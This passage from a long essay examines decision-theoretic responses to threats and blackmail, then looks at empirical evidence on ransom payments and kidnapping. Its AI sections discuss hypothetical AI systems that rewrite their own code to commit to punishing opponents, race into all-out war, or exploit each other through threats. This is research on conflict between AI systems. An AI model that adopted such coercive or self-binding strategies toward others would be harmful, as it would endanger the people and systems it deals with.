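Repeated offers cause another problem. Suppose the child proposing the split asks for 11 sweets and, if that fails, offers 6 to 6. If the second child judges each offer separately, she accepts the first 6/11 of the time and always accepts the second. The proposer then averages 6 sweets from the first offer and 5/11 × 6 from the second, or about 8.7 in total. The second child can prevent this by refusing to consider any further offer, but then she also loses deals with people who had good reason to improve their first offer.

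The rule reduces how often a target has to refuse. But when the random choice comes out as "refuse", paying would still be better for her from that point on.

### Schwarz's objection

In Schwarz's example, a blackmail victim must pay $1 or be ruined. He thinks it would be insane for her to refuse, even if the blackmailer can predict her choice extremely reliably, though not infallibly. FDT's defenders reply that someone who would refuse probably wouldn't have received the letter. Schwarz questions how this is relevant to a person who has received it, since she can choose whether to pay but not whether to be blackmailed. He accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other shares.

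The accuracy threshold makes FDT's advice less extreme than it sounds. If ruin means losing $1 million, a victim should refuse under FDT only if the blackmailer's predictions are wrong less than about once in a million times. If the predictions are very good but less accurate than that, she should pay according to both FDT and Schwarz. Their answers differ only above the threshold.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They argue that people who follow it get more of what they want, and that it would be strange to hide the correct theory of rationality from a beloved daughter for fear that she would do worse by believing it. Schwarz replies that the result depends on who is being compared, since among people who have already received a letter, those who pay do better. He accepts that people who refuse may do better over a lifetime, and that an engineer designing an agent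 should care about this. But he argues that the best design still depends on the agent's surroundings. For example, if someone punished everyone who followed FDT, the engineer should choose another theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no theory does well where people are punished for holding it, so such cases are unfair tests. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival. But they admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Schwarz says a defender of CDT could call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box.

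Schwarz's own counterexample is about having children rather than threats. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. A man who followed CDT would stay childless and be happier.

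One reader objected that the story is inconsistent if the father was certain to decide as the son does, because every generation would then need the same explanation. Schwarz replied that he meant the link to be likely but not certain, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT does better here. This case is more damaging to FDT than the $1 demand, because a policy of refusing blackmail at least spares its holder some threats, whereas the man here supposedly owes his life to his father's policy.

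Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average than those who follow CDT. But he thinks the right test is how well people choose across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them. The two sides can therefore agree on who ends up richer in a blackmail case and still disagree about whether the victim should pay.

### The visible bomb

MacAskill devised a case that removes even the victim's uncertainty. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one, and she left a note saying that she expected this. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in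 the universe, so nobody will learn what you do.

Under FDT, you take the left box. If your policy is to take it, you will almost always find it empty and save $100. You also have a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, but before you know what is in the box, the policy is the better gamble unless you value avoiding such a death at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect, which is that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one that gives you the most.

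Demski defends taking the left box. He thinks a description of a decision problem should include how people come to face it, and that a theory should be judged on that whole process. Almost no one who would take the left box ever sees a bomb. The person who does is like a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that it was a bad bet.

The comparison helps show that the policy was reasonable. But the gambler has already lost, while the person looking at the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. MacAskill can agree that the policy was a good bet and still ask why that person should now accept a loss she can avoid.

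MacAskill also suspected that judging acts by earlier probabilities would mean ignoring evidence. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus, it seems you should still choose avocado under UDT. Demski answers that a policy can assign different acts to different discoveries, and the best policy in advance is to eat whichever you turn out to like. Observations can therefore change what you do under UDT, but seeing the bomb doesn't, because the predictor's forecast depended on what you would do when you saw it.

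Dai noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw no bomb, it took the left box, as anyone would. The predictor should then have left that box empty, so the bomb must be there because of her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Your choice on seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the forecast, so under UDT you take the right box and live.

If the simulation did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone who cared only about herself would take the right box, because she would lose nothing by it if she were the simulation and would save her life if she were real. Dai says UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you. He considers this a real problem if UDT is meant to guide humans, who plausibly have such values. It matters less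 for an AI system, because there seems to be no reason to build one with those values.

Another commenter replied that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take the left box. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she could say she had never bound herself and so had no reason to burn. He didn't know how to answer her unless someone could show that her selfish values were mistaken.

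MacAskill, like Parfit, would judge a person's disposition to refuse separately from each refusal. Demski thinks that judgments of decision methods, policies and acts should agree, so that the best way of deciding leads to the best policies and those policies lead to the best acts.

The defenders' strongest point is that nobody can get the full benefit of a policy while planning to abandon it when following it would hurt them. Suppose you adopt the policy of taking the left box but plan to drop it if you ever see a bomb there. The predictor simulated exactly that situation, so she would foresee the exception and put the bomb there, and you would pay $100 nearly every time. In the same way, someone who plans to refuse blackmail unless a letter actually arrives is a payer, and a good enough blackmailer will treat her as one.

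This is a good reason for a potential victim to adopt the policy without exceptions, if she can, before anyone predicts what she will do. It doesn't show why she should keep to the policy once the prediction has gone wrong. Bratman's objection to drinking the toxin applies to her too, because refusing can no longer achieve the policy's purpose.

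## Why a policy of refusal may not settle who yields

A person with a policy of refusing threats has to know which demands it covers. If she treated every unwelcome consequence as a threat, including foreclosure, she would stop paying her mortgage. She may also meet a threatener who has resolved to punish every refusal, whatever his victims' policies are. She hoped her policy would make him adapt to it, but his resolve puts the same pressure on her.

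### Lenders and boulders

A bank tells a borrower that it will repossess her house if she stops paying. If the bank can recover its money by selling the house, it would repossess even if it had said nothing, so in Schelling's terms it has given a warning rather than a threat. A borrower who ignores the warning will lose her house, and her refusal won't discourage banks from repossessing other houses.

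Some supporters of FDT have turned this distinction into a test. An announced harm is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off than if he had never announced it. By this test, the threatener in the simple game is making a threat and the bank is not.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a related test for the law, which sometimes condemns people for threatening a lawful act to get an agreement and sometimes doesn't. He argues that such a threat is unlawful coercion only if it is contrived, meaning that the speaker would not have done the act if he had been unable to threaten it.

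Reputation makes both tests harder to apply. Suppose house prices have fallen, and the bank would spend $30,000 to repossess a house that would sell for only $20,000. The bank repossesses it anyway so that other borrowers keep paying. If only this loan counts, the bank loses $10,000, so it was making a threat when it said it would repossess. If the other loans count too, repossession may be worth the cost, in which case the bank was only giving a warning. But a kidnapper who kills a hostage so that the next family will pay could also claim that he was only giving a warning.

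Policy-level reasoning can reach an answer without settling whether the bank's announcement is a threat. The bank lent the borrower money because it expected her to repay, just as the driver rescued the hitchhiker because he expected her to pay in the city. If the bank had expected the borrower to stop paying whenever repossession became unprofitable, it would have lent her nothing. She should therefore keep paying, even if the announcement counts as a threat. One suggested definition of extortion follows this reasoning. Under it, you are dealing with an extortionist if you would be better off with others expecting you not to pay, and with a trading partner if you would be better off with them expecting you to pay.

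The same approach applies to a boulder rolling towards a walker. She loses 10 if she steps aside and 50 if it hits her. Her policy does not affect whether a loose boulder rolls towards her, so she should step aside. Now suppose someone pushed the boulder to clear the path because he expected her to move. Her possible losses are the same, but he would not have pushed it at someone he expected to stand her ground. If he predicts well enough, she should stand her ground under FDT.

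The walker may not be able to tell whether a boulder came loose or was pushed. Suppose the man on the hill never misjudges anyone. A walker who never steps aside then meets only loose boulders, while one who always steps aside meets both kinds. Never stepping aside is the better policy only if loose boulders make up less than a fifth of those she would meet if she always stepped aside. A walker who can tell them apart does better by standing her ground only against pushed boulders. But then anyone who wants her off the path has a reason to make his boulder look like an accident.

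A threatener can also change his own motives so that he enjoys inflicting the harm. He then no longer loses by carrying out his threat, so the cost test no longer rules out giving in to him. Supporters of the test answer that if he changed himself in order to influence his victim, the test should use the motives he had before. That seems right, but the victim then needs to know how the threatener came to have his motives as well as what they are.

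### One side's deterrence is the other side's threat

In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A robber makes a threat because refusing him leaves the victim worse off than her baseline, which was to walk home unharmed with her money. A shopkeeper selling bread makes an offer because a customer who declines is no worse off than before.

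"Expected" can mean predicted or morally required. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. Most people would probably agree, but the answer depends on a moral judgment as well as on the payoffs.

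A state's promise to retaliate shows why this matters. Suppose a neighbour would gain 10 by invading, and the state would lose 10. The state loses 1 by announcing that it will retaliate. If it does retaliate, it loses a further 5 and the neighbour loses 50. Relative to what would happen without the announcement, these payoffs are exactly those of the simple extortion game, with the would-be invader as the target. By the cost test, the state has made a threat. It is also an extortionist by the definition based on expectations, because the neighbour would be better off if everyone expected it to ignore such announcements.

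Suppose the state could predict its neighbour well enough, and wouldn't bother to threaten a neighbour that was going to invade anyway. A neighbour that followed FDT should then invade. For the same reason, a blackmail victim who followed FDT should refuse to give in. Nozick's moral baseline separates the two cases, because the neighbour had no right to invade. FDT does not, because it takes an agent's goals as given. Its supporters can reasonably say that a theory of rational choice isn't meant to decide who deserves to win. But then aggressors, like victims, can follow a policy of refusing threats.

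When two sides disagree about the baseline, each may sincerely think that it is only deterring the other. Suppose two states claim the same island, and the first has a garrison there. The second says it will shell the garrison unless the soldiers leave, and the first says it will shell a port in return. The first state sees its warning as a promise to answer an attack, while the second sees it as a threat meant to protect an illegal occupation.

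Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) imagines a similar dispute in *The Commitment Races problem* between two artificial general intelligences, AI systems able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each rewrites itself to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than it would get under the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

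Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the first system can gain up to 5 while the second still gains 10. Each further unit for the first reduces the second's gain by 2, so either could gain at most 10. The Nash solution gives the first 5 and the second 10, since 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If the first insists on 6.7 and the second on 10, no deal can satisfy both, although neither is asking for more than it considers fair. The two definitions agree when the sides are in identical positions, so the disagreement may go unnoticed until the systems face a problem in which their positions differ.

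### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo uses this example in a broader argument about agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters enough. When two such agents meet, each gains by making a binding commitment first. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, when they know least about each other and are most likely to commit to something disastrous.

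"Early" here depends on what an agent has learned, which may not match the order of events. A driver playing chicken who throws out his steering wheel wins only if the other driver finds out before throwing out his own. As with Schelling's letter writers, two people who commit without knowing what the other has done can make incompatible commitments.

Kokotajlo thinks this could be a worse problem for AI systems than for people. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have taken the threat very far, but an AI system might be able to rewrite its code so that it would follow through. It might also be hard to retaliate against, and it might not expect to meet enough other powerful agents to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow updateless decision theory (UDT) from then on, and was later glad that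 he couldn't bind himself to it. He presented the argument tentatively and said he wasn't certain the problem was big.

The simple extortion game shows why choosing a policy doesn't remove the conflict. A sensible target might refuse threateners who adapt to her policy, because refusal discourages them, and pay those who would have threatened her anyway, because refusal wouldn't stop them. But a threatener who knows this has a reason to stop adapting. The table gives the threatener's payoff first.

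| | Target refuses everyone | Target refuses only threateners who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener adapts to the target's policy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener threatens regardless and punishes every refusal | −6, −50 | +9, −10 |

Each side wants the other to learn of its commitment and give way. A threatener who commits himself gains only if more than 40 per cent of targets pay. A target who commits herself to refusing everyone gains only if more than 80 per cent of these threateners back down when they find out, since she risks losing 50 to save 10. In the earlier example of the stock-market virus, releasing the virus would cost the researcher as much as it cost his target. He would need 60 per cent of his targets to pay, while a target would need only a third of such researchers to back down. The payoffs therefore affect which side has the better gamble, even when both reason about policies.

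*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* gives an extreme example of a player who doesn't adapt. Two players each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named, and otherwise both get nothing. One player follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes FDT. Another LDT player can expect at most $5 against her, because the game is symmetrical. But a rock with $9 painted on it gets $9, because her best response is to name $1.

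If nobody painted the rock to exploit her, she should take the $1. If someone painted it because he expected her to settle for $1, she could instead name $1 slightly less than five times in nine and a higher amount the rest of the time. The painter would then average less than the $5 he would have got from an equal split, and she would give up about 44 cents on average. This discourages painters who think about how she will respond, but not one who has already decided to paint $9 on every rock he finds.

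UDT may not end the race, even though its followers don't need to rush to bind themselves and can later do whatever a wiser version of their past self would have committed to. Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that they still have to choose between learning about an opponent and keeping an advantage over him. In chicken, a driver could wait to see what the other does and swerve only if he has to. But if the other driver learns this, he will hold his course and win. To prevent that, a driver who follows UDT ignores what he learns about his opponent and decides based on what he believed beforehand.

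With the payoffs used earlier for chicken, a driver can expect to do better by holding his course if he believes the other driver is more than about 95 per cent likely to swerve. If both start with that belief, both hold their course and lose 100, although each has chosen the best policy by his own estimate. Soto adds that even thinking about an opponent can produce information that a driver would regret having. This gives the driver a reason to stop thinking early and act on cruder beliefs.

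### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. In a game where two players divide $10, he would concede to an unfair demand seldom enough to make it unprofitable, however early the other player had committed to it. He expected the correct version of this reasoning to apply in all such cases. He had developed an earlier version of his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and he suggested similar doubt about commitment races.

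Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it plausible that clever agents would just try to win the race, or would mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky then agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

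DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), explains that Yudkowsky's rule would need one of two conditions to prevent conflict. The first is that nearly every agent capable of entering such a bargain adopts the rule and agrees about what is fair. Sharing a decision theory would not ensure this, because agents could still model the problem differently or expect different things of others. The second is that an opponent chooses whatever policy does best against yours. But you have refused to let your policy depend on his so that he can't exploit you, and he may refuse to let his depend on yours for the same reason.

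Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to compromise. Suppose one thinks a fair deal would give each side 100. If the other rejects that, the first will accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other makes similar concessions from its own idea of fairness. They may reach a deal that wastes a little but avoids a fight. Since each concession also leaves the other side slightly worse off, neither gains by pretending to have a more selfish idea of fairness.

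DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure works once both sides join, but doubts that both would always join. He imagines an AI system called Friendly, which shares human values, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident Friendly will back down if the alternative is a costly fight. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear such a fight and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joins, but to check the promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

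Conflict may still be rare. DiGiovanni expects that capable AI systems will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and that aggressive demands will be uncommon because more kinds of agents will accept fair ones. Kokotajlo argues that bullying is a poor strategy when many potential victims have defences against it. He also notes that people have developed norms of fairness and still have stable societies, although they often handle threats badly. Both still question whether intelligence alone removes the problem.

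Soto gives one reason to doubt this. As an AI system learns more game theory, it may also have to deal with other systems that have learned just as much. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, said in a 2023 interview with Filan that an AI system may be very good at responding to others and still end up in a bad Nash equilibrium. People can often rely on conventions built up through long experience of one another, but AI systems that meet for the first time may have none.

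### Reducing the harm when neither side yields

Even if nobody can guarantee who will yield, it may be possible to make a failed threat less harmful. To do this, Baumann proposed giving an AI system a surrogate goal, an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. If the system is as willing to give in to prevent the sphere as to protect what its owner values, an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead. If the system refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere does no harm to anything the system's owner values.

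Suppose the target in the simple game pays 60 per cent of the time. It loses 10 when it pays and 50 when it refuses, an average of 26. With a surrogate goal, refusing leads to no real harm, so the average loss falls to 6. The extortionist also needs a reason to switch to threatening to make the sphere. If making the sphere costs him 4, instead of the 5 he would spend on inflicting real harm, his average gain rises from 3 to 3.4.

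The surrogate goal doesn't stop the threats, and it may attract a few more. When the extortionist loses 4 instead of 5 by carrying out a threat, the payment rate above which threats are profitable falls from 40 per cent to about 36 per cent. A target known to pay 38 per cent of the time would now receive threats, when before it would have received none. The system must also take threats against its surrogate goal as seriously as threats against what its owner values. If it were less willing to pay to prevent the sphere, the extortionist might go back to threatening what the owner values.

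In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a more general idea, which they called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. In their setting, people delegate a game to representatives, such as AI systems, and can change the game slightly before the representatives play it. The change is safe if it leaves none of the people worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game. The people therefore don't have to agree on who should yield, or even know who would.

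For example, suppose two companies each send an AI system to settle a dispute. Each system either presses its claim or yields. If both press, the resulting fight costs each company 10. If only one presses, its company gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each company gets 2. In one equilibrium, each system presses with probability 3/13, or about 23 per cent, so the other does equally well whether it presses or yields.

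The companies now agree to replace the fight with a mock fight that costs each of them only 1. They instruct their systems to behave exactly as if it still cost 10.

| Arrangement | Each system presses | Both press | Average for each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fight costing 10 | 23% | 5% | 1.54 |
| Mock fight costing 1, treated as costing 10 | 23% | 5% | 2.02 |
| Mock fight costing 1, treated as costing 1 | 75% | 56% | 0.50 |

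If the systems follow their instructions, each company is better off whenever both systems press and no worse off otherwise. This is true however often the systems press, so the companies don't need to know the 23 per cent figure. But if the systems take the lower cost into account, they press 75 per cent of the time in the new equilibrium. The companies then do worse than they did with real fights, because mock fights happen so much more often.

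Each company therefore needs some assurance that the other's system won't become more aggressive. Oesterheld told Filan that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people, because developers can choose an AI system's goals and change its code. DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements the closest thing he knows to a solution that becomes more workable as AI systems become more capable, though he doesn't consider them guaranteed to work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

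### Iran as a test of refusal

*Iran and FDT* (2026), an essay written during a war involving Iran and the Trump administration, describes Iran as the closest real example of a state that never gives in, and argues that refusing has harmed the country. Decades of sanctions and bombing have devastated its economy, driven many of its richest and best-educated people abroad, and left it dependent on unsavoury allies. The essay argues that Iran would have done much better to seem unthreatening while it built up its strength, as China did under Deng Xiaoping.

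Part of its explanation is that Iran's opponents don't learn reliably from past refusals. Every four to eight years, a new American administration may persuade itself that Iran will give in this time. If each one made a threat and carried it out whatever Iran's record was, then with the losses in the simple game, refusing would be worthwhile only if conceding would have multiplied the number of threats by more than five.

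The essay also argues that Iran's opponents are not simply blackmailers, because they have real interests in its nuclear programme and regional allies. If so, some of what Iran treats as threats may be closer to warnings, and selective concessions could leave both sides better off. The problem of the baseline recurs here, since an American official might describe sanctions as a response to Iranian aggression, while an Iranian official might describe the nuclear programme as protection against American aggression.

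According to the essay, Iran's leaders adopted this policy because of revolutionary ideology, the memory of the 1953 coup and the political danger of seeming to submit to the United States, not because they had reasoned about threats. That makes Iran a poor test of whether people who reason well about policies do better. Its experience is still some evidence of the harm refusal can bring, although nobody can observe how many demands Iran would have faced if it had conceded, or how many threats its refusal prevented.

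A reader objected that FDT recommends refusal only against someone whose behaviour depends on a good enough simulation of you, a condition the reader thought was almost never met. The rule of never giving in comes from a fictional society in one of Yudkowsky's stories, and the story doesn't fully explain the theory behind the rule. The reader is right about FDT, so Iran's losses don't refute it. But if the condition is rarely met between states, FDT also gives a government little reason to refuse, and the government has to rely on ordinary evidence about whether concessions bring further demands.

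## Whether paying ransoms brings more kidnapping and extortion

Kidnapping offers some of the most direct evidence on whether concessions bring further demands, because researchers can count abductions and compare governments that often pay ransoms with those that usually refuse. In a 2012 speech, David Cohen, the US Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, said kidnappers seeking ransoms seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew nobody would pay for them. Researchers who have since looked for this effect disagree about whether it exists.

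### Kidnappings after a successful negotiation

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler tested Cohen's claim on political kidnappings from 1978 to 2013, grouping the hostages by nationality. The first group was Americans and Britons, whose governments say they never pay. The second was citizens of the other European Union countries. The third was citizens of ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of these ten are in the EU, so the second and third groups overlap heavily. The table gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won a concession, as Jenkins reports in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018).

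| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU, excluding Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The groups differ less than their governments' public positions suggest. Jenkins thinks the high American figure before 2001 may include concessions by other governments, as well as the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran.

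Brandt and colleagues then estimated how much the kidnappers' successes raised the rate of later kidnappings. Their model treats kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can change abruptly at certain dates. They concluded that successful negotiations led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the whole period from 1978.

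In the passage that Jenkins quotes from the paper, 87 per cent is the increase in kidnappings of Americans and Britons that their governments supposedly avoided by refusing to pay. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a university press release, instead says that countries that negotiated faced up to 87 per cent more kidnappings than countries that did not pay. Despite their government's refusal, Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 since 2001 by Horner's count. Sandler expected them to be the main target whatever their government did.

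Sandler described conceding as trading one hostage for another, because each hostage freed leads to roughly one more abduction. In an earlier study, Brandt and Sandler estimated two to three more, as Detotto, McCannon and Vannini note in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (2012).

These estimates may attribute to ransoms an increase in kidnappings that a war caused. When a war makes foreigners easier to seize, kidnappings rise, which creates more chances for a negotiation to succeed. The model allows the underlying rate to jump, which removes some of this problem, but not if the war and the ransoms begin at about the same time. In the model, the increases come after 2006 for the EU group and after 2008 for the ten countries. Jenkins points out that some of the kidnappers active after 2001 were al-Qaeda groups in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets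 than Americans or Britons.

### Hostages counted by nationality

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage abroad from 2001 onwards. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. A West Point study of jihadist kidnappings, which Jenkins summarises, likewise found that nationality affected what happened to hostages but apparently not who was taken.

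Counts like these leave out how many people were there to be kidnapped. If, to use invented figures, 10,000 Americans and 4,000 French citizens had been working in the dangerous places, kidnappers would have taken 2.3 per cent of the Americans and 3.6 per cent of the French. A French worker would have been about 60 per cent more likely to become a hostage. That is close to the lowest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates for the period, even though the raw counts seem to show that Americans were at greater risk.

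The numbers are also small. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year, with annual totals ranging from one to 19. If conceding would have raised the average by 87 per cent, to 15, a single year at that level would not have looked unusual, so a large effect is hard to detect or rule out.

Jenkins, who has worked on hostage cases since the 1970s, doubts that the US policy of refusing ransom influences many kidnappers. Some have never heard of it. Others have reason to disbelieve it, because families, employers and other governments often pay for Americans. Many don't care, since a hostage also brings publicity or protection against bombing. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and a gang that wants cash has no reason to care whether a government or a family pays.

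Secret payments make the comparison even less clear. Gilbert (2018), in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive*, describes significant evidence that governments cheat when their own citizens' lives are at stake, and names France, Spain and Switzerland as reportedly the worst offenders in Europe. A researcher who doesn't know about a payment will count the case as a refusal, even though the kidnappers were paid.

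The two studies may both be right if ransoms encourage kidnapping without directing it at anyone in particular. A ransom for a Spaniard can pay for the seizure of whichever foreigner the group finds next. In North Africa, that money would mostly have led to more European hostages, even if nobody chose them because of their governments' policies. This would be evidence for the funding route and against the view that kidnappers study each government's record or predict its response. It would also mean that countries that refuse to pay suffer some of the kidnappings that other countries' payments cause.

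### What refusal costs the hostages

Refusing to pay seems to be much worse for people already in captivity. New America found that 81 per cent of jihadist groups' EU hostages other than Britons went free, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, but murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. Jihadists' hostility to the United States probably explains part of the difference. But 12 of France's 16 hostage deaths came after it began to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues in 2010. Some of those hostages died during the rescue attempts or because of them.

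A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of kidnappings that a payment causes. Suppose that conceding raises a hostage's chance of going free from 25 to 81 per cent, and that each concession leads on average to r further kidnappings, which also end in concessions. If r is below 1, one payment leads in total to

r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r)

later kidnappings, and 19 per cent of those hostages do not go free. Conceding therefore leaves fewer hostages dead or in captivity as long as 0.19 × r/(1 − r) is less than 0.56, which means that r must be below about 0.75. If policy explains only half of the difference in release rates, the limit falls to about 0.6.

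Sandler's estimate of one new hostage for each one freed is above both limits. If he is right, a government that always pays will eventually lose more hostages than it saves. If New America's finding means that r is close to zero, paying is much better for hostages, though this calculation leaves out the attacks that ransoms finance. A family that cares only about its own relative can ignore r and compare the two rates, 81 per cent and 25 per cent.

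### Escalation, diversion and hope

Some individual histories show more clearly how kidnappers respond. In September 1969, Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the US ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. Kidnappers then took the Japanese consul general, and the government again met their demands. It released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June 1970 and eventually 70 for the Swiss ambassador, seized that December. The growing demands suggest that the guerrillas were learning what the government would give, although one movement's successes can't show whether the same people learned or others copied them.

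Uruguay refused to release prisoners, and kidnappings continued there too. Many were for publicity and came with no demand. Kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after brutal campaigns against the groups responsible. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions does. He also tentatively finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it. That would make sense if a ransom adds to the other rewards of kidnapping, which remain when a government refuses to pay.

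In Argentina, the government refused to give in to kidnappers, and the guerrillas targeted companies instead. Their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected officials but put business executives at greater risk. Ransoms also brought the groups more money than other crimes could. Uruguay's guerrillas had to rob about thirty banks to raise $1 million, while the Argentine groups could get that much from one kidnapping.

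Kidnappers may respond even to the hope of a concession. Aparicio and Jetter (2020), in *Captivating News in Colombia*, studied a proposal for the Colombian government to exchange prisoners for political hostages held by the FARC, a guerrilla army. News coverage of the exchange and kidnappings might rise together for some other reason, so they used foreign disasters to isolate the effect of coverage. When a disaster killed many people in a country with a large Colombian population, Colombia's leading newspaper had less room to cover the exchange. The method assumes that these disasters affected the FARC's kidnappings only through the news.

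They estimate that one article about the exchange raised political kidnappings to 2.9 times their daily average over the next ten days and cut ransom kidnappings by a third. Ransom kidnappings were about thirteen times as common as political ones in Colombia, so total kidnappings may have fallen even as the FARC took more hostages to trade.

The exchange never took place, so the FARC had no payment from it to learn from or to spend. This result is therefore the best support here for the fourth route, in which someone makes a threat because he foresees a concession. But articles opposing the exchange had much the same effect as articles supporting it, so the FARC seems to have responded to the attention the idea was getting and probably wasn't carefully forecasting what the government would do.

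### Italy freezes the family's assets

In March 1991, Italy passed a law requiring the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's immediate family, which they could previously do at their discretion. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping. Like Schelling's devices, it was meant to protect families by taking away their ability to pay.

Kidnapping for ransom largely disappeared from Italy over the next few years, but most of the fall came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 511 kidnappings across the country from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year. The law was in force for less than four years of the second period. Barbieri and Mete treat the freeze as only part of the explanation, and give more weight to police behaviour and to the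 pressure on politicians to protect hostages' lives.

Another common explanation is that drug trafficking had become safer and more profitable than kidnapping. Several historians think ransoms helped the ’Ndrangheta enter the drug trade. If so, the ransoms financed more crime but eventually helped reduce kidnapping.

Jenkins also sees little apparent effect from the bans on paying ransoms in Italy and Colombia. But in their encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping*, Vannini, Detotto and McCannon say that limiting a family's ability to pay does reduce kidnapping, though they warn that it may also change how long captivity lasts and how many hostages die.

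Detotto and colleagues (2012) studied 134 victims who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. Captivity was significantly shorter after the 1991 law, while their measure of the chance of arrest made no significant difference. In their model, a kidnapper holds out as long as the family's offers are rising fast enough to make up for the risk that the police catch him or the hostage escapes or dies. A family that can't sell its assets can't keep raising its offer, so the kidnapper gains less by waiting. The finding suggests that the law changed how kidnappers bargained, but doesn't show that the law deterred anyone. The sample also leaves out 28 deaths, so it can't show whether shorter captivity came with more killing.

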